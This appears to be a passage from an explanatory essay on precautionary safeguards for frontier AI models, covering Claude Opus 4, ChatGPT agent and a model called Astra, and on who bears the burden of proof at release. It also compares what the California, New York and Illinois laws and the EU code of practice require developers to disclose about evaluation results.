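In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that reached a danger threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test leads to more protection. Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic could not rule out that the new model needed the stronger safeguards.

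The safeguards included programs that monitored conversations and blocked detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing the model's weights would take longer and be easier to notice. The safeguards required moderate extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later found the model was below the threshold.

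Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. OpenAI explained that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it. This is a good reason for caution, because if a test is too weak to detect one small step, comparing each model only with the last could show "no significant change" every time while the ability kept growing.

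An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the product was dangerous, but thought releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the decision as a practice for other developers to follow.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and automatically monitored every use of it as an agent.

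By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections. It had planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first, and it expected the protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

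If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. One confirmed suspicion does not show how often such precautions are necessary, and the safeguards on Opus 4 may have been more than that model needed. But the precaution with Astra also gave OpenAI time to run better tests, which settled the question.

### Who should have to prove what?

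The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, because strong evidence would settle the decision regardless of who had to provide it. An inconclusive result lets the release go ahead if critics have to show that the model is dangerous, but stops it if developers have to show that the model is safe.

One argument for putting the burden on developers is that they choose the tests, hold the records and profit from the release. A developer who may release a model after an inconclusive test has little reason to pay for a better one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a legal duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that this duty, then in New York's RAISE Act, would give people recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

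The European Union also puts the burden on developers. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable. They recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

Opponents reply that nobody can prove a danger absent, because no number of clean trials shows that its rate is exactly zero. For the rarest harms, even the largest feasible test provides little evidence. A law that required such proof would stop safe models along with dangerous ones. Delaying a model can also hurt people it would have helped. OpenAI argues that models such as Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

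California's lawmakers were cautious about restricting developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes its successor, SB 53, as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

A failed test is not permission to release a model, even though no test can prove that danger is absent. A rule can require the probability of danger to be below a stated level and let developers meet it with safeguards, limited access and monitoring as well as tests. Such a rule would not burden the maker of a spam filter, because the probability that a spam filter is dangerous is tiny even before testing. The harm from delay also matters, and L already includes it. Anyone who thinks delay is very harmful can argue openly for a lower L, and others can challenge the figure. Defenders may also get much of the benefit of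 a dangerous model through restricted access, as OpenAI intended with Astra.

### What the law requires developers to report

Three American states have passed similar laws: California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

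| Rule | What it requires about evaluation results | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The public |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same in machine-readable form, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The public, with redactions |
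| EU code of practice | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with details of how the developer ran and scored the tests | The EU's AI Office |

None of these rules expressly requires developers to disclose failed or incomplete tests. The state laws require only summaries, and a developer could probably comply without reporting the number of trials or the elicitation method.

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who wrote "we found no evidence of danger" while knowing that the test had crashed might break this rule. If the developer left the test out of the summary, a violation would be harder to establish, and the public would know as little about the test as it did about Campbell's doubts over the unpublished 1918 plates.

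New York's amended RAISE Act has no general ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

Auditors in Illinois will be able to see unredacted documents, so they may find tests that a public report omits. They will have to check whether the developer followed the law and its own published framework, but they won't have to judge whether a test could have found the danger. If the developer promised a working test in its framework and never completed one, an auditor could report a violation. If it promised only to "assess" a risk, a weak test might be enough to comply.

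The EU code comes closest to requiring disclosure of failed tests. Its phrase "all results" should cover unfavourable and inconclusive ones, although a developer might argue that a test that crashed at the start had no result. Signatories must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If the developer sampled from all runs, five samples would have a 92% chance of including at least one crash if 40% of the runs had crashed, but only a 23% chance if 5% had.

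The code also covers weak elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must also leave a safety margin in case the tests still understate what the model can do, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

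Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. Other developers have to show compliance another way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Lawmakers could require disclosure of failed tests without deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* argues that reporting rules should make organisations disclose their method instead of prescribing one. Such a rule could require AI developers to list every safety evaluation they started, the number of void runs in each, and the standard they set beforehand for calling a result uninformative, none of which would reveal how to build a weapon.
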